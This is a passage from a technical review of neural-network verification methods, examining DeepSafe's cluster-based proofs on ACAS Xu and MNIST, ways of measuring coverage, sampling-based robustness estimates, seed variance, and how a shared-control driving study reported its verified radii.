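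Gopinath and colleagues say that unrepresentative training data can cause the network and the cluster to both be wrong about a region, but they offer no specific remedy. Such errors are harder to notice because the solver reports success and produces no counterexample to inspect. In the aircraft experiment, domain experts confirmed the regions that the solver had proved safe, but such a review requires experts who know the right answer between the data points.

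### The ACAS Xu experiment

Gopinath and colleagues ran DeepSafe on one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with 2,662,704 labelled inputs in five dimensions. Clustering produced 7,100 clusters with more than one point and 146 with a single point, giving 7,246 centres, or one for every 367 labelled inputs. Checking every centre against the four wrong labels takes at most 28,984 queries, while a local check at one fixed distance around every labelled input would take up to 10.7 million. However, the two sets of queries would not certify the same space, because the shrunken regions omit many of the labelled inputs.

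The labels were the network's own answers, not an independent record of correct advice. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) explain that domain experts listed important values for each input. The researchers ran the network on every combination of these values and verified its answers before using them as labels. They do not describe how they verified more than 2.6 million answers.

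The network agrees with every label in the dataset by construction, so the solver can find new disagreements only between the grid points. If the label verification missed a mistake, the wrong label would enter the clusters as a true one, and a proof could then certify it. The density ranking also partly reflects how closely the experts spaced their values, and it does not measure how often aircraft meet in the positions those values describe.

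The 2017 paper and the 2018 white paper also give different sizes for the network. Gopinath and colleagues describe eight hidden layers with 300 ReLUs each, whereas Păsăreanu and colleagues describe six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. The smaller size matches the one Reluplex's developers gave for these networks.

Gopinath and colleagues ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours for each. In the 2017 version they report these results:

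| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Safe against all four wrong labels | 18 |
| Safe against some labels, with timeouts for the others | 9 |
| Timeouts for all labels | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |
| No result reported | 4 |

The 40 clusters are 0.55 per cent of the total, and the 18 completely safe ones are 0.25 per cent. The same 45 per cent success rate should not be expected in the remaining clusters, because the 40 were the densest and the method assumes that dense clusters are the most likely to be safe.

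In 2017, verifying the 7,100 multi-point clusters at up to 12 hours each could have taken one machine almost ten years. Solvers are much faster now. The 2025 verification competition allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu query, and at that limit all four queries for every multi-point cluster would take at most 38 days on one machine. Some queries would probably still time out, because the competition's properties and regions differ from DeepSafe's.

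### How experts reviewed the counterexamples

For the six clusters with counterexamples, Gopinath and colleagues asked the network's developers which ones represented real errors. The developers wanted a counterexample to have the same intruder heading and the same speeds for both aircraft as nearby, correctly classified inputs, and to differ only in the distance and direction to the intruder.

The researchers turned this advice into two further checks. In one, they fixed the three values at the centroid's values, which left a two-dimensional slice through the middle of the region. In the other, they fixed them at the most common combination in the cluster. Since this second slice may not pass through the centroid, they used Pythagoras's theorem to reduce its radius and keep the search inside the ball. For example, if the ball has radius 5 and the slice is 3 away from the centre, the slice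 has radius 4.

In two of the six clusters, Reluplex proved that neither of the two slices it searched contained a counterexample of the kind the developers had asked for. This does not make the two regions safe, because the original counterexamples still exist and there are many other slices.

The other four clusters did contain counterexamples that met the developers' condition. In some of them, the network advised a strong left turn where the cluster's label was a strong right turn. The experts accepted the counterexamples as valid errors, but described them as small-range or border cases too minor to cause concern. The automatic check alone would have given all six clusters the same result.

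### The later ACAS Xu figures

Later work found many more safe regions. In October 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues reported 177 regions for ACAS Xu, of which 125 were completely safe and 52 were safe against particular labels. The 2017 version of Gopinath and colleagues' paper had reported 18 and 9, respectively.

The number of labelled inputs is the same, so it is plausible that the clustering did not change. If so, the 177 regions are 2.4 per cent of the clusters. Păsăreanu and colleagues do not report how many clusters they ran the solver on, so the increase could come from checking more clusters, better results on each cluster, or both.

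One of the proved regions has its centroid at (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33), where each number is a normalised input, and an L1 radius of 0.28. The network advises "clear of conflict" everywhere in this region. A single input can change by up to 0.28 if the others stay fixed, but if all five change equally, each can change by only up to 0.056.

### The MNIST experiment

DeepSafe's clustering reduced the number of inputs to test far less for images than for the aircraft network, ACAS Xu. Gopinath and colleagues clustered the 60,000 MNIST training images and obtained 4,524 clusters with more than one image and 3,029 with only one. This left one centre to test for every eight images. Single-image clusters made up 40 per cent of the total, compared with 2 per cent for ACAS Xu.

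They ran Reluplex on the ten densest clusters, 0.13 per cent of the total, again with a limit of 12 hours each. None was completely safe. Of the 90 queries, one for each of the nine wrong labels in each cluster, 88 produced counterexamples. The other two were for the label with the lowest score at the centroid in each of the two densest clusters.

Gopinath and colleagues say the result is unsurprising because MNIST networks are known to be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They converted the counterexamples to images and checked them by eye. The examples they published are images of a 1 that the network misclassifies as 8, 4 and 3.

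The size of the regions probably contributed as well. For MNIST they used the L1 norm for both the clustering and the proofs, on the grounds that it measures similarity better than L2 in high dimensions. But the radius is the average L1 distance between a cluster's images and their mean, and the solver can distribute that much change across the pixels in any way. Suppose the images differ from the mean by 0.1 in each of 200 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The radius is then 20, which also allows the solver to change 20 pixels from black to white. That is enough to draw a line ten pixels long and two pixels wide, which in some places would turn one digit into another. Such a region has no single true label, so even a perfect classifier would fail the check.

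A radius that fits a cluster of data can therefore be far too large for a proof. DeepSafe tries only one radius, so the experiment does not show whether smaller regions around the same ten centroids would have been safe.

Many clusters contain only a single image. Gopinath and colleagues suggest two explanations for clusters with few points. If the density is low, the dataset may have too few examples in that area, and the engineer could add more and retrain the network. If the density is high, noise or redundant attributes may be forcing the algorithm to keep splitting. In that case, they recommend clustering on fewer, more abstract features. This could produce larger groups, but a ball in feature space does not correspond to a ball of images, so the verifier would need a different description of the region.

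The 3,029 single-image clusters have an average radius of 0, so an engineer who wants to certify any space around these images has to set the radius another way, usually with the same search that a local check uses. The data-driven method therefore has no advantage over local verification for these images.

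## How can coverage be measured?

DeepSafe assigns every labelled input to a cluster, so its clusters appear to cover the whole dataset. Its proofs cover much less, because Gopinath and colleagues queried only the densest clusters, and each successful proof applies to a shrunken region around the centroid. When verification methods are compared, the definition of coverage can change which one looks better.

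### Four measures that can disagree

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Data coverage | The share of a dataset's points that lie inside certified regions |
| Volume coverage | The share of the input domain's volume that lies inside certified regions |
| Probability coverage | The chance that a fresh input, drawn from the distribution the network meets in use, lies inside a certified region |
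| Certified share of a test set | The share of test inputs for which a verifier has proved robustness within a fixed radius |

Suppose a network takes one number between 0 and 1, and 90 per cent of the inputs it receives in use are below 0.1. If an engineer certifies the interval from 0.2 to 1, volume coverage is 80 per cent but probability coverage is at most 10 per cent. If the engineer instead certifies the interval from 0 to 0.1, volume coverage is 10 per cent and probability coverage is 90 per cent.

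Data coverage depends on where the data came from. For evenly spaced points it would be close to volume coverage, and for a log of past inputs it would be closer to probability coverage. The ACAS Xu dataset is a grid of values that experts chose, so its data coverage would not measure how often real encounters between aircraft fall inside a certified region.

The certified share can be high even when the regions cover very little. If ten local checks with a radius of 0.001 all succeed, the certified share is 100 per cent, but the ten intervals together fill at most 2 per cent of the range. Data coverage would also be 100 per cent if the engineer counted only the ten tested inputs, because each one lies inside its own region. Data coverage is informative only when the engineer counts inputs that were not used to choose the regions.

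Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that neighbourhoods of MNIST training images cover 0 per cent of the test images. A test image is usually much farther from the closest training image than that training image is from an adversarial example. In the case they illustrate, the adversarial example is 0.2 away from the training image in the L-infinity norm, so the certified radius must be smaller than 0.2, and the test image lies well outside it.

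Geng and colleagues get much higher data coverage from a different kind of region. For each digit, they list the ReLUs that are active, and those that are inactive, for nearly all of its training images. The region is the set of all inputs that produce this activation pattern, however far they are from any training image. They report that a pattern they could verify covered up to 84 per cent of test images.

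Coverage depends on how strict the definition of "nearly all" is. If a ReLU has to behave the same way for every training image of the digit, the pattern lists few ReLUs and many inputs follow it. The paper's counts for the ten digits then add up to about 97 per cent of test images following their own digit's pattern, and 208 cases of an image following another digit's pattern. If 99 per cent agreement is enough, the patterns list more ReLUs, and the figures fall to 78 per cent and 24 cases. At 95 per cent agreement, they are 29 per cent and one case. These figures include every image that follows a pattern, but an image counts towards data coverage only if the verifier has also proved the pattern safe.

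### Cluster membership is not certification

The same caution applies to DeepSafe's clusters. An input in a cluster lies in a certified region only if it is within the cluster's average radius, measured in the solver's norm, and the solver has proved that region safe. In the six-point example from the previous section, only two of the cluster's six points lie inside the diamond that the solver searches, so even a successful proof would give a data coverage of one third.

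Every MNIST training image belongs to a cluster, but Reluplex proved no region completely safe, so data coverage for complete safety is zero. The two regions without a counterexample for one wrong label could at most count towards targeted coverage against that label, so anyone reporting coverage has to state the property as well as the region.

For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues report the number of safe clusters but not how many labelled inputs lie inside the proved diamonds. The share of safe clusters does not give the share of inputs covered, because clusters contain different numbers of inputs, and the densest may have many more than average.

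Measuring data coverage fairly also requires inputs that the clustering has not used. DeepSafe clusters all the labelled data, which leaves none to check the regions against. An engineer could hold back a random sample before clustering and count how many of its points fall inside the certified regions. This count requires only a distance calculation for each point and region, without a solver.

### How volume behaves in many dimensions

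Suppose a network has n inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, and the certified regions are boxes with a half-width of 0.1. Each box is 0.2 wide, so five fit along each dimension, and tiling the whole input space takes 5^n boxes.

| Number of inputs | Boxes needed to tile the cube | Largest share that 60,000 boxes can fill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | All of it |
| 25 | About 3 × 10^17 | About 2 × 10^−13 |
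| 784 | About 10^548 | About 10^−543 |

Tiling is practical in five dimensions. The 3,125 boxes are fewer than DeepSafe's 7,246 clusters for ACAS Xu, and they leave no gaps. Many would contain a boundary between two labels and so fail a robustness check, and the engineer would have to split those into smaller boxes. In 25 dimensions, a solver that handled one box per second would need more than nine billion years to check them all.

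With 784 dimensions, even a certified box around every MNIST training image would fill almost none of the cube. The figure in the table is an upper limit because it assumes that the boxes never overlap or extend beyond the cube. Real images have many black pixels, and a box loses half its width in each of those dimensions because brightness cannot go below 0. Larger boxes do not solve the problem, because each of the 60,000 would have to be 0.98 wide to fill even 1 per cent of the cube, and a box that wide would allow almost any change to a mid-grey image.

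In high dimensions, a small change in radius can greatly change the volume of a region. Halving the radius in 25 dimensions leaves 1/2^25 of the volume, or about 3 × 10^−8. In 784 dimensions, reducing the radius by 1 per cent removes more than 99.9 per cent of the volume. The largest regions therefore dominate any total volume, even if many small ones contain far more of the data.

The safe ACAS Xu region whose centroid and radius appeared in the previous section shows how little of a five-dimensional domain one region can cover. It is a diamond with an L1 radius of 0.28, so its volume is 0.56^5 / 120, or about 0.00046. If each normalised input has a range of length 1, the region fills at most 0.05 per cent of the domain, and about 2,200 regions of this size would match the domain's volume. If all 125 regions that were found to be completely safe in 2018 had been this size, they would have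 filled at most 6 per cent.

### The objection that most inputs are noise

A random point in the 784-dimensional cube is an image in which every pixel has an unrelated brightness, which looks like static on an old television. Handwritten digits make up a tiny part of the cube, so a method could certify a huge volume of static without covering any digits, or cover nearly all the digits people write while certifying almost none of the cube's volume.

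Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, acknowledge this problem in seeking proofs over the whole domain. They note that their property covers both "meaningful inputs and meaningless noise". Restricting it to meaningful inputs is possible in theory but would require a formal description of them, and generally none exists. They argue that a proof for all inputs is still valid for the meaningful ones, whichever those are. This argument works for a proof over the whole domain but not for a method that certifies only part of the cube, because the certified part might be noise.

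The objection is much weaker for networks with a few physical inputs. Most combinations of a distance, two angles and two speeds describe a situation that two aircraft could be in, even if some are rare, so an uncertified part of the domain is a real gap. But volume still depends on the scale used for each input. If a network takes a distance between 0.01 and 10 kilometres and an engineer certifies everything beyond 5 kilometres, the certified part is about half the range on a linear scale but about a tenth on a logarithmic scale.

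Volume is also useful for comparing regions of different shapes around the same centre, such as DeepSafe's diamonds, which fill about 5 per cent of the balls that the clustering proposed. If the regions have the same shape, their radii give the same information as their volumes and are easier to read. For images, reporting the radius together with a measure that uses real data is more informative.

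### What a random sample supports

Local checks leave gaps between their regions, but if the tested inputs are a random sample, they do support a statistical conclusion about the rest. Suppose an engineer draws 300 fresh inputs at random from the distribution that the network will meet in use, and a verifier proves robustness within radius r around every one. Let p be the share of the distribution at which the network is robust within r. The chance that all 300 inputs pass is at most p^300. If p were 0.99, this would be

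0.99^300 ≈ 0.049,

and for any smaller p it would be lower still. The engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of the distribution has a robust neighbourhood of that size. The 95 per cent describes the procedure: when the true share is below 99 per cent, a sample leads to this false claim less than one time in twenty.

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the failure rate the claim allows. Supporting a claim of 99.9 per cent takes about 3,000 inputs without a failure, and 99.99 per cent takes about 30,000. If one of the 300 inputs fails, the claim drops to about 98.4 per cent. A timeout has to count as a failure, since discarding inputs that are hard to verify would bias the sample towards easy ones.

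The calculation does not depend on the number of dimensions, so 300 checks support the same conclusion for a network with five inputs as for one with 784. This goal is therefore far more practical than covering volume. With the verification competition's 100-second limit for many image queries, 300 local checks take at most about eight hours on one machine.

The conclusion assumes that the inputs are drawn independently and from the same distribution as those the network will receive. Both assumptions can easily fail. Three hundred consecutive frames from one car's camera show much the same scene, so they may provide little more evidence than a few separate images. A sample from summer does not support a claim about winter, and an attacker who chooses the inputs is not drawing from the distribution. The engineer must also choose the network and the radius before looking at the results, since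 trying several and reporting the best makes a false claim more likely.

Even when the assumptions hold, the result guarantees nothing about a particular new input. If night-time images make up 0.5 per cent of the distribution, the network could fail on all of them without contradicting the claim. An operator who receives a night-time image cannot tell from the 99 per cent figure whether it is one of the exceptions. The image also almost certainly lies outside all 300 certified regions. The sample shows that most inputs would pass a check of their own, but it does not measure probability coverage, which is the probability that an existing proof already includes a new input.

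The same arithmetic can measure probability coverage. The engineer fixes a set of certified regions, then takes 300 fresh inputs and counts how many lie inside a region. If all of them do, the probability coverage is at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For neighbourhoods of MNIST images, the count would probably be zero, judging by Geng and colleagues' result.

Sampling is also a poor way to find the worst case. A network's confidence margin is the gap between its best score and the next best. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen looked for the smallest margin above which a given perturbation never changes the network's answer. Sampling can only underestimate this value, because it may miss the most confident inputs that still change label. The lower bounds from their verifier were 9.2 times those from sampling a dataset and 25.6 times those from sampling random images. However, some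 of the inputs the samples missed may be meaningless, so these ratios do not show how many realistic failures a sample would miss.

### Estimating robustness across a distribution

Some safety targets are too strict to check by counting failures. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) cites aircraft guidance that the chance of an "extremely improbable" failure should not exceed 10^−9 per hour of operation. To support even a rate of 10^−9 per input, one would have to test about three billion inputs without a failure. *RoMA* instead estimates the rate from how close the network comes to failing.

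The RoMA method generates random perturbations of one input within a fixed L-infinity distance and records the highest confidence score of any wrong label for each perturbation. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates how often they would exceed a chosen threshold. For one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a robustness score of about 96 per cent. RoMA does not count wrong answers with confidence below the threshold as failures, on the grounds that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low.

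The scores were normally distributed for only 1,282 of the 10,000 test images. For the rest, RoMA applies a power transformation that often makes the distribution normal, and it reports a failure if this does not work. The statistical test for normality can detect large departures from a normal distribution in the sample, but the estimate depends on the far tail, where the sample has few points or none. Levy and Katz's claim that the test guarantees a sound result is therefore too strong. The method also assumes that perturbations are random, like scratches on a lens, so a network can score 99.98 per cent and still have an adversarial input that an attacker could find.

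*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA from single inputs to whole categories. The tool draws inputs with a given label, discards those that the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on each of the others and averages the scores. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz tested it on an image network with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and perturbations of up to 0.04. Each category took less than 21 minutes. The average scores ranged from 99.52 per cent for cats and ships to 99.91 per cent for airplanes.

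They then used Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the chance that a sample average is far from the true average, to calculate the chance of an error of more than 5 percentage points. It was below 0.16 per cent for every category. But the bound depends on the range of possible scores, which Levy and colleagues set to five standard deviations either side of the average, based on the scores they observed. If scores could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a sample of 100 images would give no useful bound for an error of that size, and 95 per cent confidence would require about 740. Their small error probabilities therefore come mainly from the assumption that no unsampled image has a much lower score.

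The comparison between categories has even weaker support. The highest and lowest scores differ by 0.39 points, far less than the 5-point tolerance. The airplane images were all of one airliner, the Airbus A320-200, which also appears in the training data. Levy and colleagues expected a high score for that reason, but the score describes the network's behaviour on A320s, not on airplanes in general.

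Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, made an earlier proposal that combines sampling with proof. They call a network probabilistically robust if

Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where x and x′ are independent draws from the input distribution and f gives the network's scores. In words, if two realistic inputs are within δ of each other, their scores should differ by no more than k times the distance between them, and exceptions should have a probability of at most ε. Unlike local robustness, this definition does not single out any input, and it tolerates rare failures.

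To check the property, the algorithm places two copies of the network side by side, so that the combined network takes a pair of inputs as one input. It then works backwards from the violation to find a set of flat-sided regions that contain every violating pair, which proves that everything outside them is free of violations. The regions also contain harmless pairs, so the algorithm samples from each region, estimates the probability of a violation, and adds up the estimates. If violations have a probability of one in a million, ordinary sampling would need about a million draws to see one. The algorithm therefore uses importance sampling, which deliberately draws from the rare region and weights each draw to correct for this.

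Using a proof to narrow the search and sampling to handle the remainder is sensible, but the final answer is an estimate. Mangal and colleagues published no experiments with the algorithm. Their definition is also problematic for images, because two independently drawn images are almost never close together. Even the closest MNIST test images are far apart, so at a typical radius the definition would depend on pairs that practically never occur. RoMA and gRoMA avoid this by artificially perturbing one real input, but this requires choosing a distribution for the perturbations.

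*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses that choice by learning a perturbation distribution from data instead of fixing it in advance. It defines global robustness as the average robustness at individual inputs over the data distribution. Robustness was lower when the perturbations could depend on the input, so using the same noise for every input may overestimate it. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) also starts with tests of individual inputs and combines the results into lower and upper bounds for the whole distribution.

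If the input distribution is known exactly, it is possible to prove bounds on the probability that a network's output satisfies a safety condition. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes such bounds. The method samples inputs to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, and uses regression trees to divide the input space into pieces along it. It then looks for pieces that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, giving priority to those with more probability. The lower bound is the total probability of the pieces proved safe, and the upper bound is one minus the total probability of the pieces proved unsafe. This method suits sensor noise with a well-understood distribution. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of street scenes, so for such inputs the guarantee would apply only to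 an approximate model of the distribution.

### How much the certified share depends on the training seed

All these figures describe one trained network. Training usually involves random choices, determined by a number called the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small image networks that differed only in the seed, stopping each when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy on MNIST. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with networks that recognise frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, stopping training at 84 per cent accuracy.

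| Dataset | L-infinity radius | Mean certified share | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between two halves of the test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
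| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

The MNIST networks had almost identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, yet the gap between the highest and lowest certified share was 83 points. Every network was tested on the same 100 images, so the choice of images cannot explain this gap. The fixed radius probably exaggerates the differences. The mean share falls from 82 to 22 per cent as the radius grows from 0.006 to 0.008, so a network whose certified radii are only slightly larger than another's can have a far higher share at 0.007. Comparing the networks' median certified radii would show whether the underlying differences are as large. Some of the variation may also come from how easy each network is to verify, since a timeout lowers the certified share even if the network is robust.

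Le and Cao compared this spread with 11 papers on improving certified robustness, whose largest reported gains were between 2 and 10 points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals, and Le and Cao conclude that such gains are likely unconvincing. Their evidence justifies asking for repeated training runs, but it does not show that the gains were due to luck. They tested only one small architecture with standard training. Many of the papers use methods designed to make networks certifiable, and the spread between seeds could be smaller with those methods.

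They also tested whether seeds that did well on some inputs did well on others, by splitting the 100 inputs into halves and correlating the networks' results on each. The correlation was at least 0.97 for MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 for the Mars images. Part of this contrast may be noise, because a share measured on 50 inputs can easily be several points off by chance. The Mars networks differed from one another by about that much, whereas the MNIST networks differed by far more.

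An engineer may still choose the network with the highest certified share, and its individual proofs remain valid. But because the network was chosen for its high share, that share is likely to be too high as an estimate for the whole distribution, and the engineer needs a fresh sample to support any claim about the distribution. Retraining also creates extra work for the data-driven method, because the solver has to prove every region again even if the clusters stay the same.

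## What did the direct comparison of the three methods find?

Grese, Pasareanu and Pakdamanian (2021) applied all three kinds of check to one network in *Formal Analysis of a Neural Network Predictor in Shared-Control Autonomous Driving* and concluded that the data-driven method certifies larger regions while testing fewer inputs. The method does test fewer inputs if the alternative is to check every data point. The claim about larger regions depends on a radius that, as the paper describes it, must be divided by five to be comparable with a local result.

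The University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* lists the study among the project's papers as a presentation at the AIAA SciTech 2021 Forum, an aerospace conference. The project's final report reprints the study as Appendix B.

### The network and the checks

In a shared-control car, the software drives until it needs the person to take over. The network uses 25 features from driving-simulator data to predict how long the driver will need to resume control, and assigns one of five takeover-time labels. The verifier was Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The guidance by Grese and Pasareanu draws on this study, but the guidance uses an example with only three labels, for slow, medium and fast reactions.

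With five labels, a local check needs up to four queries at each distance and a targeted check needs one. The data-driven check also excludes all four wrong labels, but around a cluster's centroid instead of a recorded input. Grese and Pasareanu note that a centroid can equally serve as the centre of a targeted check. The three methods therefore combine two separate choices, and one combination has no name of its own:

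| Centre of the region | Exclude every wrong label | Exclude one wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded input | Local check | Targeted check |
| The mean of a cluster | Data-driven check | Targeted check at a centroid |

Changing either the centre or the labels a check excludes can enlarge the region. A targeted radius is never smaller than the local radius at the same centre. If a data-driven check and a local check exclude the same labels and measure size in the same way, the data-driven region can be larger only because of its centre.

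*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which Grese and Pasareanu co-wrote, uses "contextual robustness" to mean an image classifier's resistance to haze, blur and changes in contrast. This property is different from targeted robustness, though the two are easy to confuse. The haze query checks whether any wrong label can score as high as the correct one, so it covers every wrong label, as a local check does. It differs from a local check in the region it covers, which is a straight line through the space of images. The points on this line are mixtures of the image and a uniform haze colour, from no haze up to a chosen level.

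The takeover network takes 25 features as input, so the haze version does not apply to it directly. The output condition of a query on this network determines its type, whatever the query is called. A query whose condition excludes one wrong label is a targeted check.

### From 6,138 clusters to 5,654 searches

Grese, Pasareanu and Pakdamanian grouped the simulator data with DeepSafe's label-guided k-means and kept the clusters with at least ten points. These are the results:

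| Data-driven result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Clusters with 10 or more points | 6,138 |
| Dropped because the network mislabelled the centroid | 484 |
| Regions tested | 5,654 |
| Mean original radius | 1.503 |
| Mean "verified radius" | 0.847 |
| Mean time per region | 3.38 minutes |

At 3.38 minutes each, one machine would take about 13 days to check the 5,654 regions one after another. The regions are independent, so 13 similar machines could finish in about a day. DeepSafe's 2017 experiment covered only 40 ACAS Xu clusters, at up to 12 hours each. The two studies used different networks and solvers, so comparing their times does not measure progress in either networks or solvers, but the takeover study shows that an engineer can check thousands of clusters for a network with 25 inputs.

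The method also differs from DeepSafe, which checks only one radius, taken from the data. In the takeover study, as in Grese and Pasareanu's guidance, the verifier finds how far from the centroid the proof extends, and this distance is the "verified radius". A cluster that would fail DeepSafe's single check can therefore still yield a smaller safe region.

This requires more queries. At one distance, 5,654 centroids with four wrong labels each require up to 22,616 queries, and a ten-step binary search would raise the limit to 226,160. At up to 40 queries per centroid, the mean time of 3.38 minutes would allow about five seconds per query, although a search stops early at any distance where it finds a counterexample. Counting only the 5,654 tested inputs understates the computation the method needs, and counting only inputs has the same problem for local checks that search for a radius.

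The 484 dropped clusters are 7.9 per cent of those with ten or more points. There was little alternative to dropping them, because the network gives each centroid a different label from its cluster. The centroid is then itself a counterexample to the property, and no radius around it can be verified. DeepSafe would count such a cluster as unsafe. Dropping these clusters raises the mean verified radius, which is 0.847 without them and 0.780 if each is counted as zero.

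The network may mislabel a centroid because it is wrong about the whole area, or because the mean landed in an area that truly belongs to another label. Running the network on the cluster's own points helps to separate these cases and doesn't need a solver. If the network mislabels most of those points too, it is probably wrong about the area. If it labels them correctly and fails only at their mean, the cluster may wrap around a region with a different label, and one of the recorded points would be a better centre.

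### A box reported as a ball

The study's query allows each of the 25 features to differ from the centroid by at most some amount e. This region is a box, and e is its half-width, or its radius in the L-infinity norm. The "verified radius" is a different number. As the paper describes the calculation, it is the straight-line distance from the centroid to a corner of the box, where all 25 features have changed by e:

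√(e² + e² + … + e²) = √(25e²) = 5e.

The same factor applies to every region and therefore to the mean, so a mean verified radius of 0.847 corresponds to a mean half-width of about 0.169.

Reporting the distance to the corner is fine if readers know what it is, but it misleads them if they treat it as the radius of an L2 ball, because most of that ball lies outside the box. In a region of average size, the distance to the corner is 0.847. A driver who differs from the centroid by 0.2 in a single feature is only 0.2 away but lies outside the box, so the proof does not cover that driver. It does cover a driver who differs by 0.16 in every feature, even though that driver is 0.8 away.

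In two dimensions the error would be modest. It grows rapidly with the number of features:

| Number of features | Distance to the corner | Volume of the ball through the corners, relative to the box |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41e | 1.57 |
| 5 | 2.24e | 9.2 |
| 10 | 3.16e | 249 |
| 25 | 5e | About 8.5 million |

The last row follows from the formula for the volume of a ball in 25 dimensions, which is π^12.5 / Γ(13.5) times the radius to the power of 25. Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and π^12.5 / Γ(13.5) is about 0.00096. With a radius of 5e, the ball's volume is about 2.9 × 10^14 e^25, while the box's is 2^25 e^25, or about 3.4 × 10^7 e^25.

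The solver did not check the part of the ball outside the box, so the proof does not cover it, though some of it may be safe. The largest L2 ball around the centroid that the proof covers has radius e and just touches the sides of the box. Using this ball as the certified region would be valid but wasteful, since it fills only about 3 × 10^−11 of the box's volume. An engineer can keep the whole certified region by storing the centroid and e, then checking that each feature of an input is within e of the centroid's value.

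In their guidance, Grese and Pasareanu say the network is guaranteed to give the same label to every input closer to the centroid than the verified radius. This is correct if distance means the largest change in any feature and the radius is e, but it does not follow from the proof if distance is Euclidean and the radius is 5e. They also suggest using the regions as guards while a system runs, in which case the choice of distance and radius would determine whether the system accepts a particular prediction.

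This interpretation is based on the published text, and the code that produced the results may differ from that description. If the code recorded e itself, the mean half-width would be 0.847 without conversion. The corners of such a box would be 4.2 from the centroid, almost three times the mean original radius. That would be a remarkably strong result, which is another reason to check the raw output before relying on it.

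### Putting the methods on one scale

The guidance gives local and targeted results as x ± δ, where δ is the change allowed in the input. If δ is applied to each feature separately, this range is also a box, with half-width δ, so the data-driven number to compare with δ is e.

| | Local | Targeted | Data-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | As many recorded inputs as the engineer selects | As many recorded inputs as the engineer selects | 5,654 centroids |
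| Queries at each distance | Up to 4 per input | 1 per input and target | Up to 4 per centroid, or 22,616 in all |
| Solver time | Proportional to the number of inputs selected | Proportional to the number of inputs and targets selected | 3.38 minutes per centroid, about 13 days in sequence |
| Region size in the L-infinity norm | δ | δ for one label, at least as large as the local δ at that input | e, about 0.169 on average |
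| Guarantee | One label throughout the box | One wrong label nowhere in the box | One label throughout the box |

Suppose a local check proves δ = 0.2 around some driver's data. On the common scale, this region is about 1.18 times as wide as the average data-driven box and has more than 60 times the volume, although comparing 0.2 with 0.847 makes it look less than a quarter as wide. Any local radius between 0.169 and 0.847 likewise looks smaller when compared with 0.847 but is larger on the common scale.

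The average half-width is also a poor guide to volume, because the largest boxes contribute most of it. If half the regions have a half-width of 0.10 and half have 0.24, the mean is 0.17, but the average volume is about 2,800 times that of a box with a half-width of 0.17. Two methods with the same mean can therefore certify very different amounts of space, so a fair report would give the distribution of half-widths, or at least the median and a few percentiles.

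### What the 88 per cent counts

The study's 88 per cent is the share of data points that belonged to clusters before any verification. It describes how the data grouped together, not data coverage, and would be the same for a badly trained network.

The reported radii suggest that many cluster points are outside the boxes that the solver proved safe. In a region of average size, the corners of the box are 0.847 from the centroid, so any point farther away is outside the box. A point at the mean original radius of 1.503 must differ from the centroid by at least 0.30 in at least one feature, because 25 smaller differences could not add up to that distance. The average box allows a difference of only 0.169 in each feature. Points between 0.169 and 0.847 from the centroid may be inside or outside the box, depending on whether the difference is spread across the features or concentrated in a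 few.

A point falls outside the box if any one of its 25 features is outside the limits. If each feature independently stayed within its limits for 95 per cent of a cluster's points, only 28 per cent of the points would be inside the box. To retain 88 per cent, each feature would have to stay within its limits for 99.5 per cent of the points. Features of real drivers are correlated, so the actual loss is smaller, but it still grows with the number of features.

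Once the searches finished, the researchers could count the covered points. A point is covered if all 25 of its features lie within e of the centroid of a proved region.

### Two oddities in the printed code

A separate problem is that the mean original radius of 1.503 may be too large. As printed, the code measures a cluster's original radius over the points of its parent, the mixed cluster that the algorithm split to create it. The parent also contains points with other labels, so the measured radius can be much larger than the cluster's own.

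Suppose a parent cluster has points at 0, 1 and 2 with one label and at 8, 9 and 10 with another. After the split, the lower group's centroid is 1, its farthest point is 1 away from that centroid, and the average distance is 0.67. If the program measures all the parent's points from the same centroid, the farthest is 9 away and the average distance is 4.33. A proof that holds out to distance 1 would cover every point in the lower group, but the verified radius would appear to be only a ninth of the original.

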